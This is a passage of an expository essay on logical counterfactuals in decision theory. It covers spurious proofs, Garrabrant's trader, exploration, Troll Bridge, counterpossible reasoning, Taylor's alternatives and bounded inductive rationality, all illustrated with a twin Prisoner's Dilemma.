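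5. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same in the next game.

The void bet consists of two ordinary trades. Let r be the price of "A cooperates and B defects" divided by the price of "A cooperates". The trader buys one share of the first sentence and sells r shares of the second, so the purchase costs exactly as much as the sale brings in. If A defects, both sentences are false and neither side pays anything.

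The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited profits, but not a trader that keeps its money by making bets conditional on events that never happen. The result resembles a spurious proof, because the agent acts on a claim about cooperation that nobody can refute as long as the agent defects.

A reader of Garrabrant's post pointed out another solution to the simple version with two bills. An inductor that respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved would choose correctly. Similarly, a short proof that A and B act alike would rule out the trader's bet. The problem remains when the proof is too long to find, which is when A most needs probabilities.

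### What forced exploration distorts

The usual remedy is to make the agent take each action with some small probability ε, whatever it expects to gain. The trader's bet on cooperation then sometimes counts, and the trader loses money if B also cooperates. Garrabrant shows that in the problem with two bills, an agent that explores this way learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction of about ε of cases. One drawback is that the agent will also sometimes take a disastrous action.

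Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. An agent can now take an action either because it expects the best result from it or because the exploration rule requires it, and other agents may be able to predict only the first kind of action.

If B computes the same function as A, including the pseudorandom numbers that trigger exploration, then B explores in the same games, so A learns that defecting yields 1. But suppose B only imitates A, with about the same computing power, and cannot predict when A will explore. While both are cooperating, A's rare exploratory defections yield 4 instead of 3. A learns that defecting yields more and begins to defect regularly. B learns to expect this and defects too, so both end up with 1. A never notices that its own policy changed B's behaviour, because B couldn't foresee when A would explore.

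Garrabrant's second obstacle is information that the agent would do better to ignore. Suppose the agent knows a bit b that a much stronger predictor does not, and can take either $5 or $10. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, whichever amount it takes, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 when b is 1 and the $5 when b is 0.

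A learning agent takes the $10 in both cases. When b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0, and when b is 0, the prediction brings it nothing. A poker player faces the same problem, since playing weak hands in the most profitable way would reveal when the player has a strong one. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go back to its beliefs from before it saw b and choose a policy for both cases. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed prior for the agent to return to.

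### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem that remains even after the chicken rule has eliminated the usual spurious proofs. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay where it is, which yields 0, or cross a bridge, which yields 10. But if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the first version, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff that PA proves, and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The following argument can be carried out in PA:

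1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent must also have found a proof that crossing yields something better.
3. The two proofs together show that the agent does not cross. But PA can also prove that the agent crosses, because the better proof makes it cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10.
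5. Thus, if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent also proves that staying yields 0, so it stays. Caution is reasonable for an agent that cannot prove PA consistent, but Demski objects to the reasoning behind this agent's caution. The agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

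Demski's second agent uses probabilities, which might let it weigh a small risk of an explosion against a gain of 10. It gives every theorem a probability of 1. Under a form of the chicken rule, it takes any action to which it gives a probability of 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

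Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. Staying then has the higher expected payoff, so the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it again proves that crossing yields −10. The agent stays even if an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

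Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof and stops. A learner that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough to cross.

A has the same problem if its opponent matches its action, except that the opponent defects when A cooperates only because of the chicken rule or exploration. Cooperating normally yields 3, defecting yields 1, and cooperating for either of those reasons yields 0. A can prove that cooperating yields 0, so it defects.

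A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The commenter argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, which it could do only if its logic were inconsistent, and then the bridge would explode. Demski replied that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is insane. Otherwise, the player might avoid a good move merely because they think playing it would be mad, and think so only because they avoid it.

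Demski later favoured treating beliefs about untaken actions as subjective, restricted only by a few coherence rules. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) uses this view to reject the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". The agent's estimate of the outcome of crossing no longer has to agree with every implication it can prove. This avoids the Troll Bridge problem but gives up the simple rule that made proofs useful for choosing actions.

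The problem began as an objection to Garrabrant's conjecture, which used proof lengths to identify what would really follow if a false sentence were true. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and any other action yields 5. Demski concludes that agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but that the rule makes the troll's trap possible.

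### Supposing something impossible

If A defects, the supposition "A's program returns cooperate" is logically impossible, and a conditional that begins with it is a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem meaningful. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of imagining how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP. The thought would still make sense after someone proved that P and NP differ. But in classical logic, a false mathematical statement implies everything, so no consequence is more correct than any other.

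Their first attempt uses a graph with a node for the algorithm that A and B share and an arrow from it to each one's action, so changing the node changes both. Building the graph is difficult because the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a program written in another language or disguised. Partial copies are harder still. If an opponent copies A 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, A should cooperate, since its expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting. A graph of this case needs arrows from both A's algorithm and a source of randomness to the opponent's action. It is also unclear how a change should spread to programs that predict A without containing its code.

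The second attempt replaces the graph with the proof search that starts from the best outcome and works down. The agent no longer has to locate its copies, because a proof about the whole environment covers them wherever they are. But the method fails if the environment is random or PA cannot prove the relevant implications. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that any satisfactory general method exists.

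The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal and recommended major revisions. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises three problems with supposing that a mathematical function has a different output:

- When mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to refute it, they accept every consequence, including contradictions. An agent that reasoned this way could conclude anything about any action.
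- The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, although they imply that the supposition is false. Its numbers then no longer obey the rules of probability.
- A function has outputs for many problems. If we suppose that it gives a different answer to one, it is unclear whether its answers to the others stay the same.

Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent that cooperates here". Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm the agent happens to have. A person who doesn't know which algorithm they follow can coherently imagine having one that cooperates, and this supposition is enough to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem.

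This removes the difficulty for most people but not for A, which has its own source code and can be certain which function it computes. Kocurek accepts that artificial agents may need true counterpossibles and argues that philosophers already have several workable theories of them. In one, supposing an impossibility means reinterpreting the words that express it. The agent may then treat "X and not X" as true in its own language, while a theorist uses another language to describe the agent's beliefs with ordinary probabilities. This answers Schwarz's second point. Kocurek admits that the theory is incomplete, because it still needs a way to select the reasonable reinterpretations of a sentence from a vast number of possible ones.

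### Doing without impossible suppositions

Jessica Taylor (2020), in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, argues that agents should do without these suppositions, since reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While A is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can compare ordinary implications about its actions. After it has acted, the implications about the other action are true only because their premise is false. This agent resembles the proof-searching agent and has the same trouble with spurious proofs. The account also makes it hard to judge another agent's choice, because a reasoner with more computing power may already know what that agent will do.

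Taylor's preferred alternative starts from the fact that a program with a different output is a different program. If A's actual program defects, then A would have had different source code if it had cooperated. This possible world contains no contradiction, and the derivation of spurious proofs fails because it assumes that the source code stays the same.

A critic in the discussion of Taylor's post objected that such worlds might be too different from ours to be useful. For example, if going left has always yielded 10, a world in which the agent's program goes right despite this experience may be so strange that going right yields 100 there. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine an unchanged optimiser choosing the worse option.

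Another difficulty for the proposal is that if A had different source code, B's code might or might not be different too. If A and B were copies from the same factory, their code would probably have changed together. But if independent programmers wrote them, nothing in A's history gives a reason to change B, and the link that made cooperation worthwhile disappears.

### Learning what actions are worth

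In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces a series of decisions. In each, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then sees the actual reward. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options not chosen, which avoids the question of what they would have brought.

The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

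1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason to reject it. It has to follow the hypothesis in some rounds, and the total shortfall between reward and promise in those tests must grow without limit.

Suppose A is such an agent, and B computes the same function from the same inputs. One hypothesis always recommends cooperating and promises 3. Whenever A follows it, B cooperates too, so A receives the promised 3. The second condition allows A to reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so A's estimate must eventually stay at 3 or above. By the first condition, A's average reward must then be at least 3. Because A and B always act alike, A can only achieve this by cooperating in almost every round. A different hypothesis might recommend defecting and promise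 4, but each test would yield 1 because B would defect too.

A thus learns to cooperate without proving that B is its twin or estimating what B would do if A defected. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that decision theorists have not formally explained where the conditional probabilities for such problems should come from.

They also prove that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to choose the action. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses its money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but never stops, so one that has lost its money can eventually save enough for another test.

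Garrabrant's trader could not succeed in this auction, because a hypothesis gains nothing from claims about actions the agent never takes. The paper considers combining logical induction with random exploration instead, but rejects this because a definition of rationality would then require randomness.

The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't help an agent that has to make one irreversible choice. They are also weaker when B merely resembles A. Two similar agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. But they can also settle close to any other pattern that gives each of them more than 1 on average, including one in which they nearly always defect. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether similar agents will cooperate.

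### Which disagreements a theorem could settle

A causal decision theorist can accept that B will do whatever A does and still recommend defection, because A's action has no effect on B's. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends this view with a series of problems that leads from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. In one early problem, the lesion affects the person's decision rule instead of their desires. The paper recommends smoking in the lesion problems and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and challenges opponents to say where in the series they begin to disagree. No theorem about A and B could settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which facts should guide a choice.

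What B would do if A acted differently also depends partly on definitions. A commenter on *A different angle on UDT* considers two copies of a program that always gives the same output, and asks what would happen if the output were different. The answer depends on whether one imagines changing the first copy, the second, or both. The commenter sees no objective reason to prefer one of these, and says that whether a causal agent should cooperate with its copy depends on what "could" means.

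Other disagreements are about what follows from an agreed definition, as with Garrabrant's trader and the troll's trap. Avoiding these results requires giving up one of their assumptions, as Demski does by letting estimates differ from proved implications. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their agents can also have the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor. If they can, A would have both a well-founded estimate of what B will do and a way to learn what cooperating is worth.
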